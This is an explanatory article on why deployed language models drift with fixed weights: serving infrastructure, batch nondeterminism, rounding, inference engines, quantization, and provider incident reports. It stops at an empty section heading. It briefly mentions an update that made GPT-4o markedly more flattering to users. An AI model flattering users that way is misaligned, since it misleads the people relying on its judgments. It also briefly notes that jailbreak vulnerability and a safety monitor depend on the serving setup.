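# Why deployed language models change their behaviour over time: serving infrastructure, quantization, user feedback, prompts and testing

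## What is it that users talk to, and which parts of it can change?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer, the company that trains it, sets billions of numbers called weights, which define the model. Most people never handle the weights. They use the model through an app such as ChatGPT or Claude, or connect their own software to it through an API, an interface that accepts text over the internet and returns an answer. The company that runs the model for customers is the provider. Often this is the developer, but many providers run models that other companies trained. An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one named model.

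A model's weights are stored in a file and stay the same unless somebody replaces it. Yet users repeatedly report that a model has become lazier, blander or more flattering, although nobody has announced a new one. Fortune (2026) described customers who had cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD who called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Even subtle shifts in tone, accuracy or memory can set off a backlash, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

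A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, because users talk to a served system that includes everything that produces an answer: the weights, the numerical format, the hardware and software, the rule for choosing words, the instructions and settings that the provider adds, the filters, and the routing between servers and models. A provider can change most of these without changing the weights. In an app, it can also replace the weights and keep the model's name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April 2025 update made the model markedly more flattering, but OpenAI did not proactively announce it because it expected the effect to be subtle.

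### One request, step by step

Suppose that someone pastes a business plan into an app and asks whether it is any good.

The request goes to a server, and the servers can differ. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), according to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues*. It keeps separate pools of servers for short and very long inputs, and a load balancer spreads the traffic. Routing can also determine which model answers. OpenAI has used a router in ChatGPT that sends sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model, and paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The mix of chips, the balancing rule and the router's criteria can all change without a new model name.

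A system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or the maker of the application, precedes the user's words. Anthropic puts one at the start of every conversation in the Claude apps to supply current information, such as details of its products, and to encourage habits such as discussing topics factually. Many apps then add saved context. GPT-5.5 Instant can draw on a subscriber's past chats, files and Gmail, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026), so two people who ask the same question on the same day may send the model quite different text. One person's answers can also shift over the months because the saved history has grown. The model also receives settings such as the reasoning effort, which controls how long it works on a problem before answering. OpenAI periodically adjusts the default thinking time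 in ChatGPT based on ongoing experiments. The provider can therefore change the model's input without changing its weights, by rewriting the prompt, lowering the default effort or changing how saved memories are selected.

Software next cuts the text into tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The server then processes the tokens of several users' requests together in a batch, which is efficient but makes one person's answer depend slightly on other people's traffic. Chips round every intermediate result, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits of the sum, and the size of the batch affects that order. The same prompt can therefore produce different output on different runs, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. A new version of the serving software or a different limit on batch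 size changes these conditions for every user.

The server uses the tokens and the weights to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Providers also choose how precise this calculation is. Anthropic computes the probabilities of Claude's next token in a 16-bit format, although some of its chips work natively in 32 bits. Providers can also quantize the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits to save memory and time. Even when the weights stay the same, the batch size and the number and version of the GPUs can significantly change the responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

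A formula known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has the logit *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature setting is *T*, the probability of choosing that token is

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has written "The plan is" in its answer about the business plan, and only three tokens could come next, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
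|---|---|---|---|---|
| promising | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| sound | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| risky | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. At zero, the server always picks the highest-scoring token. A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability at *T* = 1. It is −0.41 for "promising" in this example, and some APIs return these values along with the text.

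If a change in the served system lowers the logit of "risky" from 0 to −1, the word's probability at *T* = 1 falls from 9.0% to 3.5%, and the service becomes a little more flattering about business plans. At temperature zero the answer stays the same, because "promising" has the highest logit before and after the change. Even at *T* = 1, someone who asks once or twice cannot notice the difference. A tester would need about 300 answers from before the change and 300 from after it to detect the difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

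Anthropic also samples only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, a method called top-p sampling. When it corrected the code that finds these tokens, it warned that the fix might include or exclude different tokens near the threshold, and that a few customers might want to adjust their settings. Some models do not allow such adjustments. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

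Safety filters are separate models or rules that check requests on the way in or answers on the way out, and can block, replace or redirect them. During long GPT-6 Astra tasks in its API, OpenAI runs a monitor that can stop a conversation for review. If a provider tightens a filter, users get refusals where they used to get answers, even though the model's weights would have produced the same text as before.

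### Drift as a change in a distribution

The server repeats the draw for each token and feeds every chosen token back in as input for the next. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = p(t_1 \mid \text{question}) \times p(t_2 \mid \text{question}, t_1) \times \dots$$

An early token matters more than its probability suggests, because the model builds the rest of the answer on it. For example, an answer that begins with "risky" goes on to explain the risks.

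Written out in full, with the provider's contribution after the semicolon, the distribution is

p(answer | question; weights, prompt and settings, serving stack)

where the serving stack comprises the hardware, software, numerical format, sampling rule, filters and routing. Batches and servers vary from minute to minute, so the distribution has to be an average over that ordinary variation. Drift is a lasting change in it.

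*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same criterion. It counts two APIs, or one API at two dates, as equivalent only if the response distribution is the same for all prompts. The cause of a difference doesn't matter, because any systematic difference can disrupt an application or a research result. Under this strict criterion, even a software update that shifts one probability very slightly counts as a change, so the criterion doesn't show whether a change is important. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) defines drift more narrowly, as unintended changes that can violate an application's expectations. But users are affected whether or not the provider intended a change, and several of the best-documented changes were deliberate.

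Drift as defined here excludes answers that wander over a long conversation because the conversation has become part of the input, which can happen without any change in the served system. It also excludes the announced replacement of one model by another, since users know they are getting something new. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, separates "version drift", where the provider delivers the same model differently, from "product drift", where the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. The definition here covers version drift and unannounced product drift. Facchini also had language models decide, in a simulated venture fund, whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, only one model was still available under its 2025 identifier. It still favoured graduates of elite universities, but the advantage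 had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size.

The most frequently cited evidence for drift fits the definition less well. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* describes this fall as happening "without any version change", but as Chauvin and colleagues point out, the versions were explicitly different. The result shows how much two versions of a model can differ, but it isn't evidence that a model with fixed weights changed while in service.

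### Four patterns that look alike to a user

Some random variation is always present. Part of it is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero the model chooses its words partly at random. The rest comes from batches, rounding and differences between servers. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and found that the log probabilities of the first token fluctuated around their averages from one request to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, explains that this can happen even though every calculation in the server is repeatable, because the user doesn't control the other requests in the batch. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again, as quoted in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift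 in Language Models* (2026). A difference of that size between two months is therefore not evidence of drift.

A temporary fault shifts the distribution of a model's outputs until someone repairs it, and until then people outside the company can't tell it from a permanent change. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding error that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures. Both models had kept the same names throughout, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their tests.

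Some changes alter a model's behaviour on a single date and then last. On 16 March 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to make it use fewer teasing phrases like "you'll never believe".

Discrete changes can also accumulate. Between 10 January and 10 February 2026, OpenAI twice shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, cut its extended setting by accident and later restored it, rewrote the personality prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, and then updated that model's style. Each change was modest, and both models kept the GPT-5.2 name throughout. Someone who used the app every week could reasonably have described the month as a gradual decline.

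Many reports of gradual decline have turned out to reflect several overlapping changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three separate changes. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025 also overlapped, and reports about them were at first hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback. Both accounts come from the company whose service was in question, but only that company has the deployment records that could separate the changes.

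### Apps and dated snapshots

How much can change without notice depends on how a person reaches the model. The maker of an app can change its configuration at any time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the system prompt of the Claude apps, and these updates do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish the versions used in other chats. A model's name in an app may also refer to more than one set of weights. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, when "GPT-6" came to the chat part of ChatGPT in October 2026, most paying plans got GPT-6 Sol, while Free and the cheaper Go plan got GPT-6 Luna.

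An API usually offers snapshots, which are versions of the model that customers request by name and that are meant to stay the same. Traditionally the name contains a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Providers also offer aliases, which are names they can point at a newer version at any time. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and the company re-pointed it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model", yet the only entry in its list of snapshots and aliases is chat-latest itself. The company recommends its numbered models for production use. Aliases also pose a risk for researchers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart, and that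 the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The form of a model's name does not show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic's model names have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while the older claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a fixed name. It reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and says this occasionally produces "minor differences in observable behavior". Such differences may affect some behaviours more than others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude model under one of these fixed names and found that one component of its bias in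 answering yes-or-no moral questions had halved, while a related component had not changed.

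## Why can the same weights answer differently on different servers?

Servers that run the same weights do not always do the same arithmetic. Changes in a server's load mostly make individual answers vary without changing their average, but new chips, new software or a bug can shift the average.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Suppose a machine rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. The order now matters:

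$$(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00 \qquad 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01$$

On the left, the first addition gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and the second addition gives the same result. On the right, the two small numbers are added first to give 0.008. Adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Language models often run with even fewer digits than that. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) added 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format and got either 1.0078 or exactly 1, depending on the order. With 32 bits, both orders gave the same result for these numbers, though this isn't true of every set. Longer sums have more possible outcomes. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000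 times, and got 102 different totals.

A model computes every logit through a very long chain of sums. It adds numbers when it multiplies matrices, weighs earlier tokens against each other (attention), rescales intermediate results, and combines partial results from several chips. A difference in the last digit of an early sum carries through all the later ones.

### How other people's requests change an answer

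The programs that compute a language model's answer hardly ever use operations in which the finishing order of a GPU's cores matters. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab therefore reject the common explanation that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they come in. They multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit.

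The size of the batch varies with the load on the server. When the batch is large, each core can add up one whole sum from beginning to end. When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits a single sum between several cores and adds their partial results. In the three-digit example, one core working from left to right gets 1.00. If one core holds the 1.00 while another adds the two small numbers, the total is 1.01.

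The server calculates each answer without using the text of other people's requests. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that most kernels (the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU) treat every request in a batch of a given shape the same way, whatever the other requests contain. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes some less obvious ways the batch can affect an answer. The serving software often chooses between kernels by counting the tokens in the batch, and two kernels for the same operation can round the result differently. The amount of a conversation the server has kept from earlier turns also matters. If it reads 100 tokens at once and then generates 50 one by one, it groups the numbers differently than if it reads all 150 at once.

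These differences are tiny, and they change an answer only where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model's next word could be either "know" or "have". On one configuration, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" was ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero, the two answers therefore used different words at that point and diverged afterwards.

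Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran requests to a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then under load. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most hardly matched again.

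A model's wording can change without its answers getting worse. In the best test of this, Xin and colleagues gave two open models the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark at three levels of load: 8 requests at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. Changing the load altered the text of the solution on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, and the final answer on 33 and 16 respectively. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points for both models, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

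On a short test with long answers, the same scatter can look like a change in ability. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For one small model that reasons at length before answering, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both figures fell to zero. The contest has only 30 problems, and the share of heads in 30 coin tosses varies by just as much, so a spread of this size can arise even if no configuration is better than the others. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

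### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab's proposed remedy is to make every kernel batch-invariant, so that it adds up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels were slower, however. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

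vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have since added modes of this kind. Gond and colleagues measured what happens in SGLang when a single user needs a repeatable answer. A server that was generating 931 tokens a second for eleven ordinary requests dropped to 415, because all eleven had to go through the slower kernels. In January 2026 they thought this might be why providers largely confined repeatable answers to debugging and verification.

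Several groups made repeatable output faster during 2026. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens in the usual fast way, then recompute them in fixed-size blocks and discard any that don't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and users who don't need repeatability see almost no slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) leaves most kernels unchanged and pads batches to a constant shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape and reports 5.4–6.9% more latency than standard vLLM, whereas vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubles latency. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes.

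An overhead of 4–17% is plausibly low enough for a provider to offer repeatable answers, though the guarantee would be narrower than customers might suppose. Xin and colleagues' system removes the variation caused by load, but its answers stay identical only as long as the model, hardware, software version and fixed values all stay the same. If the provider installs a new software version, the answers could change, though they would again be repeatable.

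### New chips, engines and sampling code

The software mostly determines how far such a replacement can shift behaviour. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text, and compared the results with those from a reference program. They used the same weights, prompts, 16-bit format and GPU throughout, set the temperature to zero, and sent one request at a time so that server load could not affect the results.

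The largest drop was 16.6 points, for a small reasoning model that solved 78.5% of the GSM8K problems on the reference program and 61.9% on the engine Ollama. Llama 3.1 8B lost 10 points on the same engine. These drops were extreme; the three Qwen models varied by less than half a point on GSM8K across all the engines, and no engine was best in every case. Pape and colleagues trace the differences to two causes. Engines have different default settings for adjusting the logits before they choose a token, which a careful operator can correct. They also use different optimizations, such as custom kernels and the reuse of earlier calculations, which change the rounding. One model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safeguards also varied between engines, by 8.9 points.

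Most of these scores were identical in all twelve repetitions, so a provider that switched engines would cause a lasting change. It is harder to say whether the model would get better or worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, one Qwen model scored 38.9% on one engine and 34.8% on another, a difference of eight questions. This may only mean that each engine consistently resolves near-ties in its own way, which fixes differences that would vary randomly under changing load. Gaps of 10 or 16 points on 1,319 problems are far too large for this explanation.

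Replacing one part of a serving engine can change many of a model's responses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that swapping only the attention software within the same engine changed the output on 39–55% of prompts.

The make of the chip seems to matter less. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used vLLM to run open models on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and tested them with questions about generated documents. For seven models tested on both Nvidia and AMD chips, accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points on average and always by less than one. The rate of invented answers differed by up to 2.6 points, but it also differed by 2.4 points between two identical Nvidia servers running the same model (24.0% and 21.6%).

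The one exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which was 2–3 points more accurate on the Nvidia chips. On the AMD chips it invented answers at the same rate, 14.38%, at three different temperatures, whereas on Nvidia the rate rose from 6.35% to 8.43%, as expected. Roig suspects the software, because the AMD servers ran a version of vLLM built in October 2025 and the Nvidia servers ran one built in December. If he is right, the model's behaviour differed noticeably between two versions of the same program built a couple of months apart, and a provider might well upgrade that often.

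### Does quality depend on the time of day?

Many users suspect that models get worse when servers are busy. Larger batches alone are unlikely to be the reason, because accuracy hardly changed in Xin and colleagues' load test. But that test used standard open-source software, and a commercial provider under heavy load could also shorten long prompts or send some requests to a copy of the model with quantized weights.

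*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) provides the main published evidence for a daily or weekly rhythm. From August to October 2025, Tschisgale and Wulff asked a dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question, about batteries and light bulbs, ten times every three hours, 6,930 times in all. They scored each answer between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.632, with no upward or downward trend over the three months. They then looked for rhythms using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves. Six frequencies stood out, and Tschisgale and Wulff attribute 20% of the variation in the three-hourly averages to them.

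This evidence is weak. None of the six waves has a period of 24 hours. The nearest have periods of 21.0 and 30.9 hours, which the paper interprets as a daily rhythm that changes shape over the week. Such a rhythm would produce periods of 21.0 and 28.0 hours, so it fits the first wave well and the second only roughly. The paper also tested about 88 frequencies and counted each as significant if it passed a threshold that chance alone passes 5% of the time. About four would pass by chance, and if the frequencies were independent, roughly one study in four would find six or more even if there were no rhythm.

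Their figures allow a second check. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so chance alone should give averages of ten independent answers a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. Working back from the strength of the six waves and their 20% share gives a variance of 0.0069 for the averages. Random choice of tokens therefore accounts for almost all of the variation, so little of it can come from a rhythm.

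The study also covers only one question and one model, and it doesn't show what caused the pattern. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest repeating it with other providers and with a model on a private machine, where other people's traffic can't affect the answers. If the pattern persisted there, server load could not be the cause.

A provider can also make quality depend on load by accident, and in 2025 one did.

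### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. It found three separate faults, none of which involved a change to the weights.

| Fault | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August, much worse from 29 August | Fix began on 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
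| Corrupted output | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Errors in finding the most probable tokens | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 |

The first fault was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers for inputs of up to a million tokens, and some ordinary requests to Sonnet 4 went to them by mistake. At first this happened to 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to the load balancer sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

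About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of this happening at least once. Misrouted messages were clustered, though, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems with Claude while their colleagues noticed nothing, and the public complaints contradicted each other.

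The effects also depended on where customers got the model. Misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults didn't affect either platform.

The corrupted output came from a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who asked in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, or obvious syntax errors in the generated code. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted an earlier notice in which Anthropic blamed a new version of its serving software for 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1. The dates match this fault.

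The last fault had the longest history, going back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Before it draws a token, Claude's serving software has to find the most probable candidates, and a large model's probabilities are spread over many chips.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. The compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, could run some steps of the 16-bit calculation in the chip's native 32 bits to save time. In a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4996. One step rounds this to three digits, so the highest probability is recorded as 0.500. The next step keeps more digits and discards every token whose probability is below that maximum, including the most likely token, because 0.4996 is less than 0.500. Either precision would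 have worked if both steps had used it.

Anthropic added a workaround for temperature zero. In August 2025 its engineers found the mismatch, rewrote the sampling code to remove it, and took out the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper fault that it had hidden for eight months. To save time, the software used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they do no harm, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

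Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method, which it found was no longer much slower, and moved some more steps to 32-bit precision. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there too, to be safe.

Anthropic tests its models before each software release and tries changes on a small group of servers first, but those tests missed all three faults, partly because a fault that affects few requests barely changes a benchmark score. On a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions where the model normally gets 90% right, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lose four questions if it spoiled half of the answers it touched. Chance alone moves the score by about nine or ten questions from one such benchmark to another, so nobody would notice. Claude also often recovers from a single wrong token, so an isolated error may not spoil the final answer. At 16% of requests,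 the loss would have been obvious on this benchmark, but Anthropic was not running its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers used. It has since said it will.

User complaints could have revealed the problem, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may look at conversations that users haven't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with a routine change to the load balancer.

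Anthropic denied that it had been saving money at its users' expense. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the running notice on its status page, said on 9 September that the company never intentionally degrades quality because of demand. The later report says the same about the time of day and server load. Nobody outside the company can verify this, but the faults are at least consistent with it, since inserting Thai characters is an unlikely way to save computing power. However, the denial covers only intentional changes. An error that appears only at certain batch sizes can appear more often at certain levels of traffic, so some users may have been right that Claude was worse at particular hours, even though Anthropic did not intend this.

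### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints that autumn about Codex, its programming tool, after it launched the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. It assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that they found several small faults, but no single large one that would explain a steady decline.

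To look for causes, the team tested each type of hardware and built statistical models to see which features of a request predicted whether users kept coming back from one hour to the next. The features included the model, the program version, the time of day, the server group and the hardware. Some older hardware did slightly worse in the tests, and the data on returning users gave this some support, so OpenAI took it out of service. The report mentions no effect of the time of day. This is only mild evidence against one, because whether people come back is a very indirect measure of how good the answers were.

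Another bug was in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. It pushed the model into sequences unlike its training data and sometimes made it switch languages mid-sentence. In one example, an English explanation ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected under 0.25% of sessions. The symptom resembles Anthropic's stray Thai and Chinese characters, and both errors occurred in a late step, close to the choice of the token. Rounding errors in earlier layers usually only reorder top candidates with nearly equal probabilities, whereas an error in a late step can let through a token to which the model gave almost no probability.

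Compaction, in which Codex summarizes a long session and starts again from the summary, did lower the test results. Each further round made them worse, and a growing share of sessions used it. Some of the decline that users felt may therefore have come from longer sessions on unchanged servers. The team also examined two extra line breaks that had been added to the model's tool instructions in the preceding months, and concluded that they made no difference. Two months of changes to the prompt hadn't lowered the test results either.

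OpenAI's investigation also missed a fault in the Codex program itself, according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), a developer's account of how he traced it. The release of 1 October 2025 contained a fault in a security measure that runs when the program starts, so the fault was on users' computers while OpenAI was investigating. The developer reported it, with measurements, on 8 January 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings.

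## What does quantization change when benchmark scores stay the same?

A quantized model is a copy of the original with its numbers rounded. Quantization replaces each 16-bit number with the nearest value on a much shorter list, which has 256 values at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. A 4-bit copy takes about a quarter of the memory, so a provider can run it on fewer chips or serve more people on the same ones.

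Rounding weights to 4 bits causes far larger errors than adding numbers in a different order. These errors affect everyone who uses the quantized copy until the provider replaces it, whereas variation caused by heavy traffic ends when the traffic falls. If a provider switches an endpoint from 16 bits to 4, the model can keep its name and nearly the same benchmark scores even though many individual answers change.

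### From a rounded weight to a different word

Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7. Four bits can represent sixteen levels, which the software spaces evenly: −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 and so on up to 0.7. It rounds a weight of 0.34 to 0.3, an error of −0.04. Because the levels are 0.1 apart, the error cannot exceed 0.05. Eight bits allow 256 levels over the same range, which cuts the largest possible error to about 0.003.

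Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the general rule. For a weight *x* in a group and a width of *b* bits, the software stores the whole number

$$Q(x) = \text{round}\left(\frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}\,(2^b - 1)\right)$$

where min and max are the smallest and largest weights in the group. For 0.34 this gives 11.4, which rounds to 11, and the eleventh step up from −0.8 is 0.3. Better methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model first and use the results to choose roundings that disturb its calculations less.

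A logit is a sum of many products, each a weight times a number that depends on the text so far. Suppose two tokens have logits of 5.02 and 5.00, and the weight of 0.34 is multiplied by 1 in the first token's sum. Rounding the weight to 0.3 lowers that logit to 4.98, so at temperature zero the model now chooses the second token. In a real model, many thousands of these errors add up and mostly cancel. Like the rounding differences between servers, they therefore change an answer only when the top tokens are nearly tied.

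At a temperature of 1, the same error has little effect. If only these two tokens were possible, the first one's probability would fall from 50.5% to 49.5%. Most of the studies below use a temperature of 0 because it makes two versions of a model easy to compare. But it also turns a one-point change in probability into a different answer, so these studies overstate how much a typical user, who gets sampled answers, would notice on any one question.

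### Weights, activations and stored context

A provider can quantize activations, the intermediate results that the server computes for each request, as well as weights. If both have 8 bits, the chip can multiply them in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. But activations are harder to round accurately, because a few of them can be 100 times larger than the average. If 256 evenly spaced levels cover the range from −100 to 100, they are about 0.8 apart, and 0.5 and 0.7 round to the same number.

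The third target is the stored context, or key-value cache. For every token processed, the server keeps two lists of numbers per layer, the keys and the values, to avoid recomputing them each time it adds a word. The cache grows with the conversation and takes up most of the memory in very long ones. Rounding it adds an error to every step in which the model weighs earlier tokens against each other. A provider can turn on cache compression in the serving software without changing the weights file.

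### Why wrong answers turn into right ones

Judged by benchmark scores alone, quantization seems to do little harm. Kurtić and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. On a standard set of benchmarks, the 8-bit versions kept 99.75% of the original's score on average, and versions with 4-bit weights kept 99.36%.

However, two models with the same score can get different questions right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared the answers of original and altered models one at a time. They introduced the term "flip" for a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Across six quantization methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by 0–2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only one method, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the activations unchanged, produced almost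 no flips.

Rounding errors correct almost as many wrong answers as they introduce, which is surprising because a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, the first choice of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 led by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right, but only 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore more often near-ties. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

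Suppose a model with those rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. It loses 30 of those correct answers, and 53 of its 400 wrong answers change. If two in five of the changed answers are now correct, it gains 21. That makes 51 flips, but the score falls by only 0.9 points.

Some flips occur without quantization. In Xin and colleagues' load test, 1–3% of final answers on GSM8K changed. Dutta and colleagues found flips on 12–30% of GSM8K problems with one family of 8-bit and 4-bit methods. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because Dutta and colleagues used older models.

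Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even if the total stays the same, because a customer wants a copy that behaves like the original. They also had GPT-4 grade two-turn conversations, and found that models with many flips did significantly worse. Kurtić and colleagues, using newer models and better-tuned methods, found much less damage in chat. On 500 difficult prompts, 4-bit weights lowered the win rate of the 70-billion-weight Llama from 57.0% to 56.3%, and that of the smallest model from 25.8% to 24.0%. So many flips don't necessarily mean that a model has become noticeably worse.

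### Volume and direction

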